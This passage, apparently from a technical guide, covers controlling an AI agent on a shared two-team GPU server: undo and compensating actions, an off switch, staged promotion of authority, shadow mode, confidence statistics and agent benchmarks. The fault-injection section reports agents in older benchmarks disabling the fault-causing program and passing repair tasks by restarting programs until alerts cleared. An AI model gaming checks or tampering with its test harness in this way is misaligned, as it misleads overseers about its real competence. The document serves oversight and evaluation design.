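- Right after the load, Team A has 60 requests and room for 58. Two waiting requests probably trigger no alert, so the change stays. The queue grows ten minutes later, when the check is over.
- The rule ignores severity during a repair. Team A's users would still notice 160 seconds without service.
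- One total score lets a gain for one tenant hide a loss for another. A load that clears two alerts for Team B and raises one for Team A would pass.
- Batch schedulers and engineers also change the server, so the agent is never the only one making changes.

An operator can fix some of this by scoring each tenant separately and repeating the check until the hold ends. The most useful part to copy is a simpler rule that the gateway should refuse any action that has no undo procedure, unless a person approves it.

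### Compensating actions

Many actions have no exact undo, so *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each action with one that compensates for it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight". Ordinary software records every action the agent takes. When an action fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative. If that also fails, it compensates for every completed action in reverse order. The software takes the pairs from the developer's settings or the agent's tool descriptions. If neither lists a pair, a language model guesses one.

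In the hardest test, agents had to book flights for three people, with the third booking certain to fail, and then cancel the first two. RAC left no bookings behind in two of three runs. Agents that relied on their own reasoning failed every time, even when their prompt explained how to recover. But with a stronger language model, RAC failed in all three runs. Perera and colleagues blame the model's hallucinations for such declines, but three runs are too few to be sure. In most of their tests, the language model had to guess the pairs, which is the least reliable way to get them.

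A GPU server has only a few actions, so an operator can write all the pairs by hand. The gateway has to undo actions in reverse order here too. The agent restarted Team A's program with a smaller share and then loaded Team B's model, so the gateway has to unload Team B's model first. If it restarted Team A's program first, only 60 GB would be free on each GPU. The program needs 72 GB, so Team A would have no service.

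Two of RAC's choices would be dangerous on shared hardware. First, it treats any action without a known compensation as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because raising an error for every harmless action, such as printing a line of text, would make the system unusable. The GPU server has a short list of actions, so it is practical to treat an action without a known compensation as having side effects. Second, RAC rolls back everything the agent did in a task. If one of five loads went wrong, this could unload four models that people are using, so the gateway should undo one numbered decision at a time.

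### Whether transactional commands improve recovery

An agent can type raw commands or submit a single transactional request, which software either carries out completely or undoes. *ANI-Gamut* (Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on an emulated network shared by many customers, where the agent had to make five changes to one customer's 25-site network. It failed in all six runs with raw commands, usually ending with about 85% of the connections in place. With transactional requests it succeeded in all six, in 3 steps instead of 40.

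In a simpler task with lost data and isolated machines, the transactional version succeeded in four of four runs and raw commands in none. An intermediate version, with restricted commands and a saved snapshot for manual rollback, succeeded in two. Bracciale and colleagues had predicted that a transactional interface would help agents return to a safe state after a mistake. The pilot doesn't show whether it does because, as they caution, the versions differed in several ways at once. For example, the transactional requests didn't require the agent to probe the damaged network before each step.

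No version harmed another customer in any run. Bracciale and colleagues attribute this to the network keeping customers separate, rather than to the commands. GPUs 0–3 don't separate models that share their memory, so the result applies only to hardware divided into fixed slices.

The gain in completed tasks is still a good reason to give the agent one command, such as "lend 80 GB from Team A to Team B until 09:10", instead of separate restart and load commands. If Team B's model failed to load, the gateway would restore Team A's share without waiting for the agent to detect the failure.

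Most of this research ran on test systems, and *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) also finds little evidence from live use across the field. The best live evidence in another survey, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), comes from Narya, an older system that predicts failures and responds with a few preventive actions. According to the survey, Narya's results from fifteen months in production are strong because the actions and safety conditions were so narrow.

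### The 08:45 load, approved and undone

Suppose Team A's owner approves the load at 08:50 and Team B's burst never comes. As before, each of Team A's users has one request open at a time.

| Time | Event | Team A's requests |
|---|---|---|
| 08:50:00 | Team A's program stops for its restart | 60 cut off |
| 08:52:40 | It returns with 0.68 of each GPU, and Team B's model starts to load | 58 running, 2 waiting |
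| 08:55:20 | Team B's model is ready | 58 running, 2 waiting |
| 09:00:00 | No burst | 58 running, 7 waiting |
| 09:08:00 | Team A's owner uses the off switch | 58 running, 32 waiting |
| 09:08:10 | The fallback controller unloads Team B's unused model | 58 running, 32 waiting |
| 09:09:00 | The owner expects the peak to last until 10:00 and agrees to a restart. The gateway holds back new requests so that running answers can finish | Up to 58 finishing, the rest waiting |
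| 09:09:30 | The restart begins | 90 waiting |
| 09:12:10 | Team A's program returns with 0.9 of each GPU, and the gateway readmits requests in groups | 90 running by 09:12:40 |
| 09:15:00 | The operator checks the server against the 08:45 record | 90 running, none waiting |

Within ten seconds of the switch, the agent can no longer act and Team B's 80 GB is free. This doesn't shorten Team A's queue, because Team A's program still has the smaller cache. The full cache is not back until 09:12:10, a little over four minutes after the switch. As with the first restart, there is no room to run a second copy in the meantime.

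The 60 answers cut off at 08:50 can't be recovered, though users can ask again. The two outages of 2 minutes 40 seconds, the time people spent in the queue, and the loss of any requests they gave up on can't be undone either. The unused hold also wasted about 78 cents' worth of memory. Letting running answers finish before the first restart would have saved most of the 60 answers.

Without the switch, the lease would have ended the hold a few minutes later, but Team A's cache would have stayed small. The owner could have avoided much of the queue by approving the undo together with the load, so that if Team B had sent no requests by 09:03, the agent would unload Team B's model and restart Team A's.

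At 09:15, the operator checks that Team A's program has 72 GB on each GPU and room for 110 requests, that every running program has a decision number or a known owner, and that the limits are unchanged. The number of requests won't match the 08:45 record and doesn't need to.

### The off switch

The off switch should be ready before anyone needs it. In the Google outage, engineers knew the cause within 10 minutes, but their switch wasn't ready until about 25 minutes in and didn't reach every region until 40 minutes in, according to the company's report (quoted in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, Congdon, 2025). On the two-team server, the switch is a single setting that the gateway reads before every action, so a change takes effect at the next request. If the gateway is faulty, disabling the agent's account is another way to stop the agent.

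The switch should stop the agent without stopping the models. On many Linux systems, stopping a service also stops every program it started. If the agent launched Team A's model directly, switching off the agent would also stop the model. The gateway should start the models under a separate service.

Either team's owner, the operator and whoever is on call should be able to use a switch that stops the agent from taking new actions, without asking anyone. A mistaken stop usually causes only a cold start or two. The switch doesn't give them control over each other's work, so unloading a model in use still requires its owner's consent. Only the operator can turn the agent back on, after finding what led to the stop. One team might use the switch every morning to avoid lending memory, so the log should record who used it and why, and a manager of both teams should review repeated use.

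Recovery software tends to have hidden faults because it hardly ever runs. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) suggests this as a reason why nobody had caught the missing backoff at Google. A monthly rehearsal in a quiet hour can cover most of the procedure:

1. Let the agent make one small hold in free memory and schedule another load for ten minutes later.
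2. Have someone who didn't build the system use the switch, following only the written instructions.
3. Ask the agent to load a model, and confirm that the gateway refuses. Confirm also that the scheduled load never starts.
4. Time how long the fallback controller takes to release the hold and start Team B's model on request.
5. Leave the agent off for a full working day, so that the fallback controller meets a real morning.

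Team A's program has to restart for software updates anyway, so each update is a chance to rehearse and time a restart without interrupting users just for practice. If the restart takes 5 minutes instead of the expected 2 minutes 40 seconds, the break-even point for a restart moves from 7.5 minutes to about 14, and the next approval request should give Team A's owner the longer figure.

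## Widening the agent's authority in stages

Once people can stop the agent and undo its loads, they can give it a little authority at first and add more as its record grows. On the two-team server, the agent can go through four stages:

1. Shadow mode. The agent decides as if it were in charge, and the gateway records its decisions without carrying them out.
2. Recommendations. The agent proposes a load, and a person decides whether to carry it out.
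3. Low caps. The agent loads models itself, but it can hold at most 80 GB, enough for Team B's program, and load once a morning.
4. Full caps. The agent works within the limits set earlier, with 140 GB of holds and a load every 20 minutes.

Even at full caps, the agent still needs the owner's approval to restart Team A's program or stop a batch job. Jarmak recommends widening authority for one class of action at a time, with a separate record for each. An agent could be at full caps for loading listed models and still in shadow mode for evicting idle ones. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* defines a system's level by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision, so an agent that recommends nine loads and carries out a tenth by itself is past the recommendation stage.

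Expanding the agent's authority should be harder than reducing it. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a framework for giving agents more autonomy skill by skill, a promotion needs both evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, while software demotes the agent automatically when quality drops. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) also lets an agent lose autonomy without anyone's permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent must not decide which evidence counts towards its own promotion. These are designs rather than test results, but they suit this system because a mistaken promotion can disrupt another tenant's service, which is worse than the few cold starts caused by a mistaken demotion.

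### What shadow mode can show

The large cloud providers offer something close to shadow mode for predictive scaling of virtual machines. According to AWS's *How predictive scaling works*, a new policy starts by making forecasts without acting on them. Alibaba Cloud advises customers to start with predictions only. Google Cloud's *Scaling based on predictions* describes a comparison of how many machines would have been overloaded in the past seven days with and without forecasting. Microsoft's *Use predictive autoscale to scale out before load demands* says customers must first set up ordinary reactive scaling as a fallback.

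These services need historical data before they can forecast. Google Cloud requires three days and Microsoft seven, though Microsoft's forecasts are most accurate with 15. AWS can start after 24 hours but recommends two full weeks. Google Cloud's forecasts cover only daily and weekly patterns, so they would miss a demonstration that Team B moved to 08:30.

Shadow mode tests the agent's forecasts but not the effects of holding memory. Team A keeps all its memory, so the record can't show whether a hold would slow its work. It also can't show whether early loading would attract extra requests, because Team B's users never get a faster first answer. Loads that would have failed to start look the same as loads that would have worked. The agent may also propose the same load every few minutes, because the server's readings still show the model as unloaded. The gateway can prevent this by adding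 simulated holds to the readings it gives the agent.

Once the agent starts to act, its forecasts become harder to judge. AWS's *Evaluate your predictive scaling policies* warns that findings are likely to be biased if a policy has already changed capacity during the evaluation period. An agent that returns to shadow mode should therefore start a new record.

### A GPU controller tested in shadow mode

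Two Adobe engineers, Ramkumar Nagaraj and Bingi Narasimha Karthik, described a predictive GPU controller in an August 2026 article for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes. They built it after a traffic spike crashed a production service. The spike arrived at 06:00 and the standard autoscaler reacted at 06:05, but the first new GPU machines weren't ready until 06:45, by which time the spike was over.

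Every 60 seconds, their controller reads the past hour of measurements and uses a small neural network to forecast demand ten minutes ahead. A separate burst detector makes it scale faster when actual demand exceeds the forecast by an unusual margin. The controller adds at most 20 pods a minute, because larger jumps overload the cluster's software. It aims for 70% utilisation and can't exceed a fixed number of replicas. The engineers wrote instructions for switching it off if its forecasts diverge from actual demand.

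The controller reportedly ran in shadow mode for more than 500 hours. During that time, 85% of forecasts were within 10% of actual demand, and the burst detector caught nine of ten spikes with two false alarms. The controller passed all 23 of its validation checks without cascading failures or oscillation.

The validation took place during a week-long hackathon in a development environment, and the article doesn't explain where the shadow hours beyond that week's 168 came from. It also doesn't report how large the errors were in the remaining 15% of forecasts, which could include the spikes. The burst detector compares the forecast with real demand, so it reacts only after a spike has begun. Catching nine of ten spikes therefore doesn't mean capacity was ready in time.

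The engineers' timeline casts doubt on their conclusion that the controller would have prevented the original crash. They base it on the controller predicting similar simulated spikes 11 minutes early, but the first machines took 40 minutes to become ready after the autoscaler reacted. With the same delay, machines requested at 05:49 would have been ready at 06:29, nearly half an hour after the spike arrived.

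In hindsight, the engineers would have added a stage between shadow mode and full scaling, with a cap of ten pods per forecast. Since the controller makes a forecast every minute, that cap would only have halved its speed, allowing it to add 100 pods in ten minutes instead of 200. A low-cap stage on a shared server should also limit the total, as the 80 GB cap does.

They would also have spent longer testing simpler forecasting methods. They suspect a well-tuned ARIMA model would have given most of the benefit with about a tenth of the infrastructure, and they couldn't explain to operators why the neural network predicted a particular number.

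### How much a good record supports

A detector that catches nine out of ten spikes has an observed success rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to over 99%. To be 95% confident that a detector catches at least 80% of spikes, an operator would need to see it catch 14 in a row, or 21 out of 22.

The large number of forecasts makes the results look more precise than they are. One forecast a minute for 500 hours gives 30,000 forecasts, but demand at 09:01 is nearly the same as at 09:00. If the hours were consecutive, they covered only about 21 mornings.

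A clean safety record has the same weakness. If each decision has a probability p of causing harm, and decisions are independent, then

chance of no harm in n decisions = (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 300, this is 4.9%. An agent that harms someone in more than about 1% of its decisions would therefore rarely get through 300 without doing so. After 300 harmless decisions, the operator can take 1% as an upper bound on the rate of harm, with 95% confidence. But 300 decisions made a minute apart take five hours and may all depend on how the agent read a single morning. For Team B's burst, each morning counts as one test, so 300 tests take 15 months of working days.

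Jarmak recommends deciding in advance what failure rate would make a promotion a mistake, then calculating how many cases it takes to rule that rate out. On the two-team server, the baseline is a timer that loads Team B's model into free memory every morning. At the earlier prices, an hour's hold costs $2.63 and an unused 20-minute lease costs $0.88. With bursts on 10 of 20 mornings, the timer costs $35 a month and a perfect agent costs $26. The agent can therefore save at most $9 a month, or 44 cents a morning. The larger savings calculated earlier came from using Team A's memory, which no stage lets the agent take by itself.

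An agent must be very accurate to save money. With these leases, the earlier agent that caught eight of ten bursts and made three needless holds would cost $44 a month, more than the timer, because a missed burst costs far more than an unused hold.

How much evidence the agent needs depends on the harm it can do:

| Possible mistake | Cost | Rate that cancels the largest possible saving | Clean mornings needed to rule it out |
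|---|---|---|---|
| Holding memory that another model needs, so that it starts cold | $10 | 4.4% | 67 |
| Restarting Team A's program while 60 people wait for 160 seconds | $120 | 0.37% | 816 |

Sixty-seven working mornings take a little over three months, and 816 take more than three years. Hard limits that rule out the expensive mistake make it possible to judge the agent in a reasonable time. Restarts fall under Jarmak's conclusion that even a perfect local record doesn't justify wider authority when it can't contain enough cases.

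The evidence could be collected faster on several servers, since ten similar ones would log 67 mornings in seven working days. But agents built on the same language model can make the same mistakes, so those mornings would be weaker evidence than 67 independent ones.

### How well agents run live systems

A record from ordinary mornings says little about rare failures. SREGym, the benchmark that Clark and colleagues used to test STRATUS and other agents, covers some of these. It contains 90 problems on a live Kubernetes system, and each agent tried every problem three times. To succeed, it had to find the cause and fix the problem in the same run. The table gives success rates without added disturbances:

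| Agent and language model | 34 problems from older benchmarks | 43 new problems with similar faults | 13 problems with new kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

The new kinds of failure include hardware faults and several faults that interact. In one case, a failing disk returned occasional read errors. Clark and colleagues ran three agents on it three times each, and none of the agents identified the disk as the cause, blaming the application instead. An agent on a GPU server might similarly keep reloading a model when the GPU is faulty.

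The figures in the last column are rough because they come from only 39 runs per agent. Claude Code succeeded in 11 of those runs, but in 19 when Clark and colleagues added unrelated disturbances, which should make the task harder. Even so, every agent did much worse than on familiar problems.

When agents misdiagnosed a problem, their repair still worked in 22 to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and conditions. Before giving an agent more authority, the operator should therefore check a sample of its reasons against the saved readings, as well as count good outcomes.

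SREGym gives an agent one incident at a time. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at once on average. Every two minutes, the agent received the alerts so far and could inspect or change the system. For each fault, it could earn a third of a point each for grouping the alerts correctly, locating the cause and repairing the fault, in that order. The final score was out of 100.

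The best of ten methods scored 41.3. It used fixed rules to group most alerts and a language model to diagnose them and plan repairs. A simple rulebook with no language model came next with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, partly because each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes before the test removed it.

Agents did much better when there were fewer faults. One agent repaired 50% of faults in runs with five, 18% in runs with ten and 0.6% in the full test. Tian and colleagues caution that the runs also differed in other ways, including how long each fault lasted. They used two inexpensive language models, and newer models than those in SREGym are now available, so stronger agents may score higher on both tests. An operator should still test an agent with several problems at once before giving it a busier server.

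Evidence from production is more favourable but harder to check. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, by Malik (2026) of Microsoft Azure Networking, describes a system of agents that repairs a large cloud provider's network. The system has five levels of autonomy, from giving advice to revising its own procedures. It moves to a higher level after sustained good results on measures such as success rate, rollbacks and human overrides. If failures in one category of incident pass a threshold, software lowers the agent's level for that category. A general rise in failures can return the whole system to giving advice.

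Malik reports that the agents resolved more than 90% of incidents of well-understood types without human help. They made unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, and none of those repairs affected customers. The paper doesn't give the number of incidents, the share that belonged to well-understood types, the promotion thresholds or the length of the evaluation period. Without those numbers, the absence of customer harm is hard to interpret. The true rate of harm from unnecessary repairs could be nearly 10% if there were 30 such repairs, or about 1% if there were 300.

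### Faults to inject before a promotion

An operator can test the agent on rare failures by causing them deliberately, on a test copy of the server or in a quiet hour. The tests should become harder as the agent gains authority:

| Before moving to | Fault to inject | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | Memory readings that are ten minutes old | Ask for new readings or propose nothing |
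| Recommendations | A false message that Team B's demonstration has moved to 08:30 | Confirm it with another source |
| Low caps | A load that succeeds but whose reply never arrives | Check the server before trying again |
| Low caps | Two models named "team-b-prod" and "team-b-test" | Load the right one |
| Low caps | A model that fails to start | Report it and stop after the permitted retries |
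| Full caps | A surge for Team A and a burst for Team B, with slow storage | Release unused holds and start no needless loads |
| Full caps | A GPU that returns memory errors | Call a person instead of reloading the model |

Clark and colleagues recommend that such tests use a real defect, such as a wrong setting, because a tool that only kills programs leaves the agent nothing to repair except the tool. They also recommend hiding the tool that causes the fault from the agent. In two older benchmarks, the agent could find and disable the program causing the fault. In one of them, an agent could pass 8 of 18 repair tasks by restarting programs repeatedly until the alerts cleared.

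Passing a test once proves little. Even three passes out of three are consistent with a true success rate as low as 29%, and ten out of ten with 69%. Repeating a test that needs one decision costs a few cents, but repeating a long one can be expensive. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 20 incidents on live clusters for testing agents. A trial took an average of 68 steps and 4 million tokens, or about $11 at the token price used earlier.

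### After a new model version or a change in traffic

An agent's record applies only to the version of the language model that produced it. In SRE-Marathon, changing only the model could turn an agent from harmful to helpful. With Kimi K2.5, Codex left users with 32% more disruption than if nobody had acted, but with GPT-5.6 Luna it left them with 14% less. Another agent, ReAct, reduced disruption by 13% with Kimi K2.5 but increased it by about 1% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because each figure averages only three runs, but nobody could have predicted the direction of the change from the agent's earlier record.

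A new version should therefore start one stage below the old one. Before the change, the operator can run the new version in shadow mode on the same readings while the old one keeps acting, for just over a cent a morning. The operator should also repeat the fault tests. If the operator adopted a new version every three months, the agent would never complete the 67 mornings it needs for full caps, so it makes sense to keep one version as long as its provider supports it. The log should record the exact version, in case the provider changes the model without changing its name.

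The agent's track record also becomes less useful as evidence when traffic changes. The Adobe engineers found that their forecasts became outdated within days when traffic patterns shifted. Microsoft says its forecasts return to full accuracy 15 days after such a change. If Team B moves its work from 09:00 to 14:00, the agent's record no longer shows how well it forecasts that team's bursts. The agent should then go back one stage until it has a new record.

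Permission to use more capacity can also outlast the reason for it. AWS customers can let a server group's maximum size rise automatically when a forecast exceeds it, but AWS warns that the maximum doesn't come down by itself. On the two-team server, any temporary increase in the agent's cap should have an end date.

### The promotion rule for the two-team server

The rule below covers one class of action, loading listed models into free memory. A harmful mistake is an avoidable action that leaves another tenant worse off, such as holding memory that a job is already waiting for.

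| Stage | Moves up when | Moves back one stage when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The agent has missed at most one of 22 bursts, at a lower calculated cost than the timer | Already the lowest stage |
| Recommendations | Over 20 mornings, the agent has matched the person's own decision at least 18 times without a harmful mistake | It misses two bursts in ten or names the wrong model |
| Low caps | The agent has gone 67 mornings without a harmful mistake, and Team A's slowdown has averaged less than 1.1 | It makes one harmful mistake, five holds in a row go unused, or Team A's slowdown exceeds 1.25 on two mornings in a week |
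| Full caps | Already the highest stage | The same things happen as under low caps |

Each promotion also requires the fault tests and the signature of a manager responsible for both teams. Software demotes the agent immediately. A new model version or a lasting change in traffic also moves the agent back one stage, and an attempt to change a limit or the log returns it to shadow mode from any stage.

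During the recommendation stage, the person should write down a decision before seeing the agent's, so the two are independent. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for recording such work, lists agreement with human decisions among the evidence for promotion, along with how often people override the agent and how stable its results are across shifts and teams. Jarmak warns against promoting an agent if people approve more of its proposals unchanged but also have to undo more of them. Actual loads also begin in this stage, so the operator can start measuring Team A's slowdown.

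The requirements of 22 bursts and 67 mornings come from the calculations above. The slowdown limits and the requirement of 18 matches out of 20 are starting points that the two teams can adjust. If bursts come on half of all mornings, the agent needs about 44 mornings in shadow mode, 20 mornings making recommendations and 67 mornings under low caps, or six and a half months in total.

The rule will hold back some good agents. An agent that makes a harmful mistake on 1% of mornings has only a 51% chance of getting through 67 mornings without one. Keeping it under low caps for longer costs the organisation at most 44 cents a morning.
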